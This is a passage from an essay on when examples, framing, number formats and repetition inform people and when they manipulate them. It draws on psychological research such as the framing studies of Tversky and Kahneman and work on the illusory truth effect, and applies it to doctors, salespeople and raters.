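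This creates a practical problem for the criterion, because a rule against exploiting cognitive biases needs a list of biases, and one of the biases usually listed may not exist. If it doesn't, a charity that put Rokia on its leaflets would not have been exploiting a bias.

### What examples and stories do for learners

Teachers use examples for a different purpose, often to explain what something is. Katherine Rawson, Ruthann Thomas and Larry Jacoby tested how well this works in *The Power of Examples* (2015). Students studied short definitions of abstract concepts, then either read concrete examples of them or studied the definitions again. In a later test, they had to say which concept each description of a situation illustrated. The students who had seen examples did better, which suggests they had learned to apply the concepts and not just memorised the wording.

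A biology teacher explaining what a mammal is can bring in the platypus because it is unusual. The example works partly because it is concrete and easy to remember, qualities that also mislead people about how common something is. But the teacher is not using the platypus to show how common egg-laying is, so the example is fair as long as no student concludes that most mammals lay eggs.

Evidence on stories is broader. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 150 comparisons involving 33,078 participants. People understood and remembered stories better than essays by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average story reader did better than about 71% of essay readers. One likely reason is that stories follow people's goals and actions, which readers already know how to interpret. For example,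 readers can tell that a character is hurt when her friends don't invite her to their party, even if the story doesn't mention it.

A fair test of the format would put the same facts into a story and an essay, but only eight of the studies controlled for content in this way. Their average advantage for stories was about the same, at 0.57, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. Mar and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the results on memory, though not in those on comprehension, and they caution against forcing all teaching into narrative form.

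In *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, Wolfe and Mienko gave 90 undergraduates facts about the circulatory system, either as a story or as expository text. According to data Mar and colleagues collected, the story's readers scored 34% on memory, against 30% or 31% for the expository texts. On comprehension they scored 17%, against 18% or 20%. So part of the average advantage of stories probably comes from their easier subject matter.

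The advantage of stories may grow over time. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann found that the effect of statistics on people's beliefs faded by 73% over a day, while the effect of stories faded by 32%.

Suppose a statistic moves someone's estimate by 20 points and a story moves it by 12. If both fade at these average rates, a day later the statistic still accounts for about 5 points and the story for about 8. At these rates, any story that starts with more than 40% of the statistic's effect will have the larger effect by the next day, since 0.27 divided by 0.68 is about 0.4. A doctor who wants a patient to remember next week that most positive results are false alarms therefore has a good reason to mention Maria, and a salesperson has the same reason to use a misleading anecdote. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese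 economic research institute, the three economists warn that unrepresentative stories can cause lasting misperceptions if they strongly affect beliefs.

Interesting details that are irrelevant to the point of a lesson can get in the way of learning. Educational psychologists call them "seductive details". Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer studied them in *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage* (1998), using a text on how lightning forms. Students whose version included added facts about people struck by lightning remembered fewer of the main ideas and came up with fewer solutions to new problems about lightning. The harm was smaller when the extra facts came at the end, which suggests that early details lead readers to organise the lesson around the wrong topic. A 2020 meta-analysis by Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope, *Keep It Coherent*, estimated that seductive details reduce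 learning by about a third of a standard deviation on average.

The added facts were true, and nobody used them to persuade the students of anything. They drew attention as a good example does, but to victims of lightning when the lesson was about electric charge. A rater who knows what a lesson is meant to explain can often spot such an irrelevant detail from the text, so relevance is easier to check than most things a rater might want to know about an example. However, a lesson that fails this check is usually poor rather than manipulative.

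### Graphic cigarette warnings

Many countries require cigarette packets to carry photographs of diseased lungs, rotting teeth or dying patients. Most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, so the photographs may tell them nothing new, but they do seem to change behaviour. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Noel Brewer and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in which 2,149 American smokers had either picture or text-only warnings put on their packets for four weeks. During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group.

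If the pictures work by making a known danger more frightening and easier to recall, they seem to count as manipulation under the bias-exploitation criterion. They also resemble the tactic of focusing someone's attention on something they fear and heightening that fear to change their mind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. Yet many people who dislike manipulation don't object to the warnings.

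American courts have also disagreed about picture warnings on smoking. In 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the first set, which included a man smoking through a hole in his throat. The judges thought the pictures were meant to provoke emotion and browbeat people into quitting rather than simply convey facts. In 2024 another appeals court accepted a redesigned set, reasoning that a picture can be factual even if it provokes emotion.

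One defence of the warnings is that people can know a statistic without appreciating it. A smoker may be able to recite the risk of lung cancer yet feel that it concerns other people. If so, a photograph can bring her feelings closer to what she already believes. Another tactic on the encyclopedia's list is to induce an emotion that makes an action seem more appropriate "than it really is". On that description, inducing fear is manipulative only when the fear exceeds what the danger justifies.

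A vaccine leaflet could carry a similar picture, such as a genuine photograph of a child in intensive care after a severe allergic reaction. It would frighten parents much as a picture of a cancer ward frightens smokers. But such reactions follow roughly one dose in a million, whereas smoking kills up to half of the people who never quit. I expect most supporters of the cigarette warnings would object to the leaflet, and the two pictures differ mainly in how often smokers and vaccinated children suffer the harm shown.

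 Someone who defends the warnings and rejects the leaflet therefore relies on facts about risk that neither photograph contains.

A smoker who knows and appreciates the dangers but thinks the pleasure is worth them could still fairly complain that the state is using pictures to wear her down every time she opens a packet. People don't agree on how much fear a one-in-two chance of an early death deserves, or on how much to give to Rokia. It is easier to tell when a picture has distorted someone's estimate of a risk than when it has distorted her feelings about it.

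### Typical and untypical cases

For estimates, at least, whether an example is fair or misleading depends mostly on how typical it is. In the screening example, about fifty of every fifty-one people who test positive are healthy, so nearly all of them can expect the same result as Maria. If a better test gave a false positive to only one healthy person in 10,000, only about one in eleven people who test positive would be healthy. Telling them Maria's story in the same words would then leave them far too relaxed.

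A listener usually cannot tell which of these situations she is in, because she does not know how the speaker found the case. Suppose a share *q* of cases fit the speaker's point. If the speaker picked a case at random, the chance that it fits is *q*, so a story that fits is some evidence that such cases are common. If the speaker searched through *n* independent cases, the chance of finding at least one that fits is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 10,000 cases to search, this is over 99.99% even when only one case in a thousand fits. The listener would almost certainly have heard such a story whether these cases were rare or common, so hearing it should hardly change her estimate of how common they are.

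How typical an example needs to be also depends on the claim it supports. A single case is enough to show that something can happen, as the platypus shows that a mammal can lay eggs, but a claim about what usually happens needs a typical case. A story can be typical in some respects and unusual in others. Maria's false alarm was ordinary, but perhaps few people write a will after a positive result. If so, her story would give patients the right idea about the test's accuracy but the wrong idea about how distressing screening is.

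The doctor could add that about fifty of every fifty-one people with this letter turn out to be healthy. A rater can check that definite claim, but only by looking up the test's error rate and how common the disease is. The figure may help the patient less than one would hope, since viewers who were told that the prison guard was unusual made little use of that information. A doctor with a choice of true stories would do better to start with a typical one.

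## Framing

A doctor who has chosen which facts to give a patient still has to choose how to word them, and different wordings of the same facts can lead to different decisions. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate relies on this effect, even though each figure follows from the other.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used "frame" for the way a decision-maker conceives of the options, their outcomes and their chances. The wording of a problem shapes this conception, and so do the person's habits and norms. Many later writers use the word for the wording itself, which is the part a speaker controls, and they apply it to at least three practices:

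- Equivalent wordings state one fact in two ways that entail each other, as when a butcher labels the same beef "75% lean" or "25% fat".
- Selective emphasis gives some true facts more prominence than others, as when a leaflet on breast screening dwells on the cancers found and hurries past the false alarms.
- Numerical format is the choice between percentages, counts and ratios.

*Presenting Risk Information* uses "framing" only for equivalent wordings. Selective emphasis raises much the same problem as Anna's silence about fetal development, since the listener misses facts that support the other side. Equivalent wordings test the bias-exploitation criterion more cleanly because both versions have the same literal content, so if one is manipulative, its wording must make it so.

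### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that a disease was going to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain programme.

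Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. People tend to start from 600 deaths when they read how many will be "saved", and from no deaths when they read how many will "die". Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of lives saved or lost is the square root of their number. Saving 200 people then feels worth about 14, and a one-third chance of saving 600 feels worth about 8, so the certain programme looks better. The deaths of 400 people feel like a loss of 20, but a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of about 16, so the gamble looks better.

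The result has held up well. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 36 research teams repeated a set of well-known experiments and found this effect again, although it was smaller than the original. David Mandel had suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two versions were not equivalent. Joe and Leif (2013) tested more precise wording in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, and still found the effect. FORRT's entry for *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* also lists a successful replication by Otterbring and colleagues (2021), who found the effect with both a real disease and an invented one.

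The medical evidence is less clear. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, 1982) reports a study in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Others read the same figures as deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation.

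In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report how 553 respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was the choice of 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths, and experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients. They think that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

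Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspect that much of the framing effect comes from a mistake in arithmetic. They repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, and 81% chose surgery in the survival version but 20% in the mortality version. Some readers of the mortality version had added up the running totals and got 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 patients. Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the mortality version for other students to say that 10 people die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. Now 71% chose surgery, compared with 73% in the survival version.

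With only 45 people in each of those groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 17 percentage points, the overall difference Macchi and Zulato attribute to the 1982 study. Their third experiment is more convincing. 430 people read only about deaths, and 17% of those who saw running totals chose surgery, compared with 68.5% of those who saw separate counts. About half of those who saw running totals said the numbers were wrong. So part of the classic result probably comes from an ambiguous sentence that clearer writing would fix. That ambiguity can't explain the surgeon's simpler case, where there is only one number and nothing to add up.

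A 2003 review of 40 experiments, *Describing treatment effects to patients*, found that people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival rather than mortality. The effect was less convincing in the better studies and in studies of actual decisions.

A change of frame can also remove a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of the students took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. Tversky and Kahneman then added up each pair for another group. The popular pair came to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair came to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and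 all 86 people in the new group chose it. Adding up the gambles is a frame, and it shifted people's choices more than the word "saved" did. But a dishonest adviser could hardly use it to sell the worse pair, because it makes the better one obvious.

### What a choice of words tells the listener

Tversky and Kahneman regard framing effects as irrational, because two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. The critique *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* denies that this is a general rule of rational behaviour. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie give the most detailed reason for doubting it.

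A patient learns the survival rate from what a surgeon says, so she also learns which wording the surgeon chose. "90% survive" and "10% die" are logically equivalent, but if surgeons tend to use one in some circumstances and the other in different circumstances, their choice is evidence about the circumstances. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore call two frames "information equivalent" only when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. They think people should respond identically to information-equivalent frames, but not to all logically equivalent frames.

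The argument uses only Bayes' rule. Let *C* be some fact that matters to the decision, and suppose that speakers are more likely to choose wording *A* over wording *B* when *C* is true than when it is false. Then *C* is more probable after a listener hears *A* than after she hears *B*. For example, suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that an operation is unusually dangerous. If surgeons talk about deaths for 60% of unusually dangerous operations and 30% of others, and about survival otherwise, then hearing about deaths should raise her estimate to 67%, and hearing about survival should lower it to 36%.

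People do seem to choose their words this way. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing effects and rationality* describes an experiment in which participants rolled a black and white die six times and reported the result. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% described the result by the number of blacks if the die had only one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. They tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected.

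Listeners draw information from a speaker's choice of frame. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People were more likely to hand over the cup that had started out full when asked for a half-empty one. Later questions showed that the participants had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

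Word choice can also reveal what the speaker thinks. Sher and McKenzie described a research team as either brilliant or incompetent, with the same success rate either way. People who then had to report on the team were much more likely to give its success rate if it had been called brilliant, and its failure rate if it had been called incompetent. A positive frame is therefore a kind of implicit recommendation. Levy makes a similar point about a prominent place on a list.

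Sher and McKenzie are more cautious about the 600-lives problem. When they gave people the full facts and asked them to describe the programmes to a committee, 81% of those who preferred the certain programme described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording does leak the speaker's preference. But most people in that study described the gamble by both its good and its bad outcomes, which the original experiment did not do. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether leakage matters much in the 600-lives problem. Even for simpler frames, their argument justifies the direction of people's response but not necessarily its size.

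Recent work on a different kind of sentence supports the general idea. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" literally says that the two groups are equal, but it treats boys as the standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 American adults read a report containing several such sentences and then said which sex was naturally better at maths. Among readers who did not name those sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, and 35% chose boys when girls were. Readers who did better on a separate test of noticing such implications were more likely to choose the group that the report treated as the standard, while scores on tests of reflective thinking made no clear difference.

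Here a frame spreads a belief that the report contradicts, and it seems to do so through a skill that makes people good at conversation. A rule that defines manipulation as exploiting errors of reasoning would therefore miss this case.

The surgeon's wording can mislead in the same way. If she talks about survival because the operation is unusually safe, the patient is right to take her words as encouragement. If she does so because the hospital earns more from operations, the same sensible inference is wrong, even though the two conversations might be identical word for word. She could reduce the danger by saying how the survival rate compares with those of similar operations, which would leave the patient less to guess from her wording.

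### Percentages and counts

Suppose 1% of the women who attend a breast-screening clinic have cancer. The test is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer?

A tempting answer is 90%, but that is the share of women with cancer who test positive, not the share of women who test positive who have cancer. Bayes' rule gives the second figure by dividing the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

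*P*(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 9%.

Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies, because they are what someone would get by tallying 1,000 women as they came through the clinic. They are easier to use because the tally already reflects how rare the disease is. There are 89 false alarms mainly because there are 990 healthy women to test, so a reader only has to divide 9 by (9 + 89). With percentages, she has to weight each rate by the size of the group it applies to, a step people tend to miss. Counts such as "90 out of every 100 women with cancer and 9 out of every 100 without it" don't help, because they leave out how rare the disease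 is and the reader has to do the weighting again.

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested the two formats by giving students a series of such problems. The share of answers that followed Bayes' rule was 16% with standard probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs meta-analyzed the next twenty years of research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016). In the version they published in 2017, 4% of people got the right answer with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

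That is a sixfold improvement, but three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many of those who went wrong had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, surveyed 342 students and found that the counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. A doctor should probably give the final answer as well as the counts, especially to a patient who struggles with arithmetic.

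Researchers disagree about why the counts help. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* describes one hypothesis, that human minds are tuned to counts gathered from experience and not to percentages. A simpler explanation is that the counts leave less arithmetic to do. If the first hypothesis is right, a doctor who uses counts is deliberately using a quirk of human thinking, and a strict reading of the bias-exploitation criterion would weigh against the wording that leads the most people to the right answer.

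Natural frequencies inform a listener only if the speaker gives all of them. If a country screened a million women at these rates, an opponent of screening could say that it falsely alarmed 89,000 women, and a supporter could say that it found 9,000 cancers. Both would be correct, but each would be using selective emphasis, and a listener who heard only one could not work out what a positive result means.

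### Relative and absolute risk

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of dying from a disease from 2% to 1%. The absolute risk reduction is one percentage point. The relative risk reduction is 50%, which is this difference divided by the original 2% risk. The number needed to treat is one divided by the absolute reduction, so doctors have to treat 100 people to prevent one death.

People respond very differently to these figures. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making* reports that when patients chose between two equally effective drugs, 57% picked the one whose benefit was presented in relative terms and 15% the one presented in absolute terms. In a study described in *What do we know about communicating risk?*, people with high blood pressure rarely refused treatment when shown the relative reduction, but 23% refused when shown the absolute reduction, 32% when shown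 the number needed to treat and 56% when shown a personal probability of benefit.

The relative figure alone is not equivalent to the others. A 50% reduction describes both a drug that cuts a risk from 20% to 10% and one that cuts it from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. A speaker who tells a patient only "50%" has said something true but left out the baseline risk, so the patient can't tell which drug she has been offered and may well imagine the first.

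Stating the original risk alongside the relative reduction may not remove the framing effect. *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* found that physicians judged a treatment more effective when they saw the relative reduction, even when they also saw the original risk and so had enough information to see that the benefit was the same.

Relative figures still have an honest use. They tend to be more consistent than absolute ones, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*. If a drug halves the risk for most kinds of patient, a doctor can apply that figure to an individual patient. Someone with a 20% risk would see it fall by ten percentage points, while someone with a 0.2% risk would see it fall by a tenth of a point and might reasonably decline the drug.

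Framing is most suspicious when a speaker mixes relative and absolute risk. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1% and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. A salesperson could truthfully say that it halves the risk of a stroke and adds only one percentage point to the risk of bleeding. This makes the benefit sound much larger than the harm, although the drug causes one case of serious bleeding for every stroke it prevents. A rater can catch this without any theory of biases by checking whether the speaker uses the same measure for benefits and harms and gives the original risk.

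### Whether some frame is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges often point out that a surgeon has to describe the operation somehow. They argue that if every description pushes patients one way or the other, choosing the one that pushes them towards the better decision isn't manipulative. Thaler and Sunstein similarly argue that there is no real alternative to steering people.

The case of the man who bumps his rival out of a crowded subway car, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is also a counterexample to this argument. The surgeon has to use some frame, but she doesn't have to choose it for its effect on the patient.

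This reply shows that framing isn't permissible just because it is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong. The man on the subway harms his rival for his own benefit, whereas the surgeon may want only what is best for the patient. The man could also have stood still and left the bumping to chance. If the surgeon chose her wording by tossing a coin, she would no longer intend the influence, but half of her patients would still hear the version that makes people readier to agree. It is hard to see what those patients would gain.

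Parmer gives a more detailed version of the case. A surgeon wants to remove a growth from a patient's throat, after which he will need a feeding tube for a long time. She suspects that he will give the tube and the pain of recovery too much weight, so she considers telling him that four out of five patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five still has it. She would tell him about the tube in either case.

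Her plan to correct one distortion with another depends on his judgement being distorted in the first place. He may care more than she does about being able to eat normally. If so, her frame replaces his priorities with hers instead of correcting his judgement. She could find out by asking him why the tube worries him, which would be better than choosing a wording based on a guess.

When Macchi and Zulato made the mortality figures clear, more than 70% of people chose surgery under either wording. Many of them may have had a stable preference that the original figures obscured. This matters because some advocates of nudging would see little point in the surgeon asking what her patient prefers, since his answer would depend on how she framed the question. She would have nothing to override if people had no preferences apart from a frame, but these results give some reason to doubt that.

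### Giving both frames

The surgeon could avoid choosing a frame by saying that out of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die. *Describing treatment effects to patients* recommends something like this because expressing information in more than one way may give patients a more balanced view.

Even when a speaker gives both frames, one has to come first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, and the order can matter. Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When good is stickier than bad*, studied people who saw one frame and then its opposite, and found that the first can linger and weaken the effect of the second. Negative frames lingered more when the subject was a possible loss, and positive frames lingered more when it was an unfamiliar possible gain. A surgeon could therefore give her patient both figures and still steer him somewhat through their order.

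Giving both frames doesn't always put people halfway between them either. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival rates, alone or with mortality rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality rates. van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, describe a similar result from an earlier study. People who read only about deaths found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than did people who read about survival or about both. The survival frame might dominate when both are present, or it might distort people's choices very little while the mortality frame distorts them a lot. These comparisons can't show which is right, because there is no independent measure of what each patient ought to choose.

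There is better evidence that showing several formats together improves accuracy. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports a study in which a treatment looked weakest to both doctors and patients when they saw absolute survival rates, and strongest when they saw the relative reduction in deaths. Those who saw absolute survival, absolute mortality and the relative reduction together judged it most accurately.

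Presenting both frames makes the message longer. The lung-cancer problem contains six numbers in one frame and twelve in both, not counting side effects. In one study that van de Water and colleagues review, people were more likely to favour chemotherapy when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction. Showing them four formats at once removed the differences in their choices but left them more confused than a single format did. Agreement between groups therefore doesn't prove that anyone understood the figures. Other studies in the review found that people read graphs more accurately when they had less to take in at once.

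A picture can sometimes show both frames without doubling the text. If the surgeon shows 100 small figures and colours 10 of them, the patient sees the survivors and the deaths together. The doctor's theatre does the same for false alarms. The surgeon still has to choose which figures to colour, and which to mention first when she explains the picture.

She could also ask the patient what he wants to hear. In a small study that van de Water and colleagues include, 25 of 26 participants preferred the positive frame and one preferred both. A patient who asks for the survival rate has at least chosen the frame himself, though he may not realise that it could affect his decision.

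## Ease of processing and repetition

People notice how easy something is to read, hear or understand. Psychologists call this feeling of ease fluency, and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. A speaker can therefore make a claim more believable without adding evidence, by wording it simply or repeating it. Both would count as manipulation under the bias-exploitation criterion, although teachers routinely do both.

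### From easy reading to judged truth

Fluency affects belief in two steps. First, some feature of the presentation makes a statement quicker to take in. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several such features, including strong contrast between print and background, readable fonts and handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent. Simple wording and previous exposure to the statement also help. Second, the reader notices the ease but not its source, and takes it as information about whatever she is judging. If she is wondering whether the statement is true, it seems truer. The people who struggled to find twelve examples of their own assertiveness made a similar inference when they rated themselves as less assertive.

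Some sources of ease deserve this trust. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* gives the example of a coherent argument, which is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may well merit more belief. Other sources, such as rhyme, have no bearing on truth. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe an experiment in which people found sayings more accurate when they rhymed. They found "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", although the two make the same claim.

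Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tried to vary only how easy statements were to read. They had 229 students judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", half of them about obscure cities. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in highly visible colours and some in moderately visible colours that were harder to read. The students called the moderately visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones true more often. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, this happened whether or not the statements were true.

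The difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied the contrast of statements in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them to be any truer. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought. If clear print manipulates readers at all, the effect is probably very small.

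### Repeated statements

The evidence on repetition is much stronger. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true. The statements were plausible, but few students were likely to know the answers. For example, one true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. The students gave ratings three times, two weeks apart, and some of the statements were repeated each time. Their confidence in the repeated statements, both true and false, rose, while their confidence in the others did not change.

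Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. They measure it by comparing either a person's first and second ratings of the same statement or ratings of repeated and new statements (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010, *The truth about the truth*). That paper's meta-analysis put the effect at 0.39 standard deviations by the first measure and about half a standard deviation by the second. The gap suggests that new statements may lose credibility when they appear beside familiar ones. This fits a finding by Dechêne and colleagues (2009), reported in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, that the effect was reliable only when people saw easy and difficult statements together. If so, a speaker who repeats everything equally may gain less than one who repeats a single slogan.

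Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, updated the evidence with 182 studies and 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with null results were missing, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. This is small, but unlike the identifiable victim effect, it survived the correction.

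Repetition is close to symmetric, in that it increases belief in true and false statements by similar amounts. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.46 standard deviations for true statements and 0.33 for false ones. At face value, these figures mean that repetition moves people towards the truth on average if more than 0.33 ÷ (0.46 + 0.33), or 42%, of the repeated claims are true. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant after they controlled for other features of the studies, so it is safer to assume a threshold of one half.

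The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first meet a claim. It was only 0.10 standard deviations in studies that asked people to judge the truth of each statement when they first saw it, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were, and 0.47 when they just read or listened. The protection from judging truth at the start seems to fade after about two days. Warning people that some of the statements might be false made no clear difference. Repetition therefore influences people most when they were not asking themselves whether the claim was true, which describes most people who see an advertisement and many who attend a lecture.

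### Whether knowledge protects people

Hasher and colleagues chose statements that students were unlikely to know about. Repetition would be more worrying if it also worked on people who knew a statement was false. Repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" surely won't convince someone who has learned that the Pacific is the largest.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). Repetition made false statements seem truer even when they contradicted facts that the same people got right in a later quiz. Participants rated the falsehoods as somewhat more likely to be true, which doesn't mean they came to believe them. Bowes and Fazio (2026) note in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* that other researchers have since found the effect with highly implausible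 statements and after delays of up to a month.

Fazio and colleagues explained their result with a model in which ease comes first. With probability *F*, the person relies on ease and answers "true". Otherwise she searches her memory and finds the relevant fact with probability *K*. If she doesn't find it, she guesses "true" with probability *G*. Her chance of accepting a falsehood is then *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*. In the rival model, she searches her memory first and relies on ease only if she finds nothing, so the chance is (1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*].

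The models' predictions differ most for falsehoods that nearly everyone can recognise. Suppose *K* is 0.9 and *G* is 0.5, and that repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of error then rises from 14.5% to 24% if ease comes first, but only from 5.5% to 6% if knowledge comes first.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports a test based on this difference. Among 198 people, repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and in implausible ones by 0.17. A model in which knowledge comes first fitted these answers well, but models in which ease comes first did not. In a reanalysis of older data, including those of Fazio and colleagues, the two kinds of model fitted about equally well, so the earlier experiments could not clearly distinguish between them.

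A second experiment in the same paper, however, suggests that reminding people of what they know does little to protect them from the effect of repetition. Before judging the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, some students read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Such hints made their answers much more accurate, but repetition still had about the same effect. People probably do rely on knowledge first when they have it ready, and repetition then influences them to the extent that they still have doubts. Older people may have fewer doubts on many subjects. *Competing cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) found that older adults tended to rely on what they knew even when a false statement felt easy to process.

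### When ease is good evidence

Despite all this, Reber and Unkelbach do not consider the use of fluency simply a defect. They apply the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces enough true beliefs, and ask whether believing familiar statements leads to true beliefs more often than chance would.

Let *p* be the share of true statements among those a person has met before, and *j* the share of them that she believes. She is right when she believes a true statement or rejects a false one:

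accuracy = *pj* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *j*)

In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, students judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of familiar statements are true, a person who judges them as these students did will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. The same formula gives the other figures below.

| Share of familiar statements that are true | Accuracy if she believes 60% of them | Accuracy if she believes 90% of them |
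|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 82% |
| 70% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 34% |
| 10% | 42% | 18% |

Trusting familiar claims therefore helps someone who reads mostly encyclopaedias and hurts someone who hears mostly propaganda, and both effects grow as that trust increases.

This argument has a gap, though. To keep the calculation simple, Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. On that assumption, a statement that is easy to process is no more likely to be true than any other statement the person has encountered. Most of what she believes is true because most of what she encounters is true, and the same would hold if she believed a random 60% of it. Ease is itself evidence of truth only if true statements become easy to process more often than false ones.

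Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect this. First, people who know the Great Pyramid's present height all repeat the same number, while mistaken people tend to give different ones, because there are endless wrong figures. Second, true statements have to be consistent with one another, and people find coherent material easier to process. People also rate correct sums as easier to read than incorrect ones. Suppose half of the claims about some subject are true, and a person has often heard 60% of the true ones but only 20% of the false ones. Then a claim that feels familiar has a 75% chance of being true. If a campaign of lies reverses those two rates, the chance falls to 25%.

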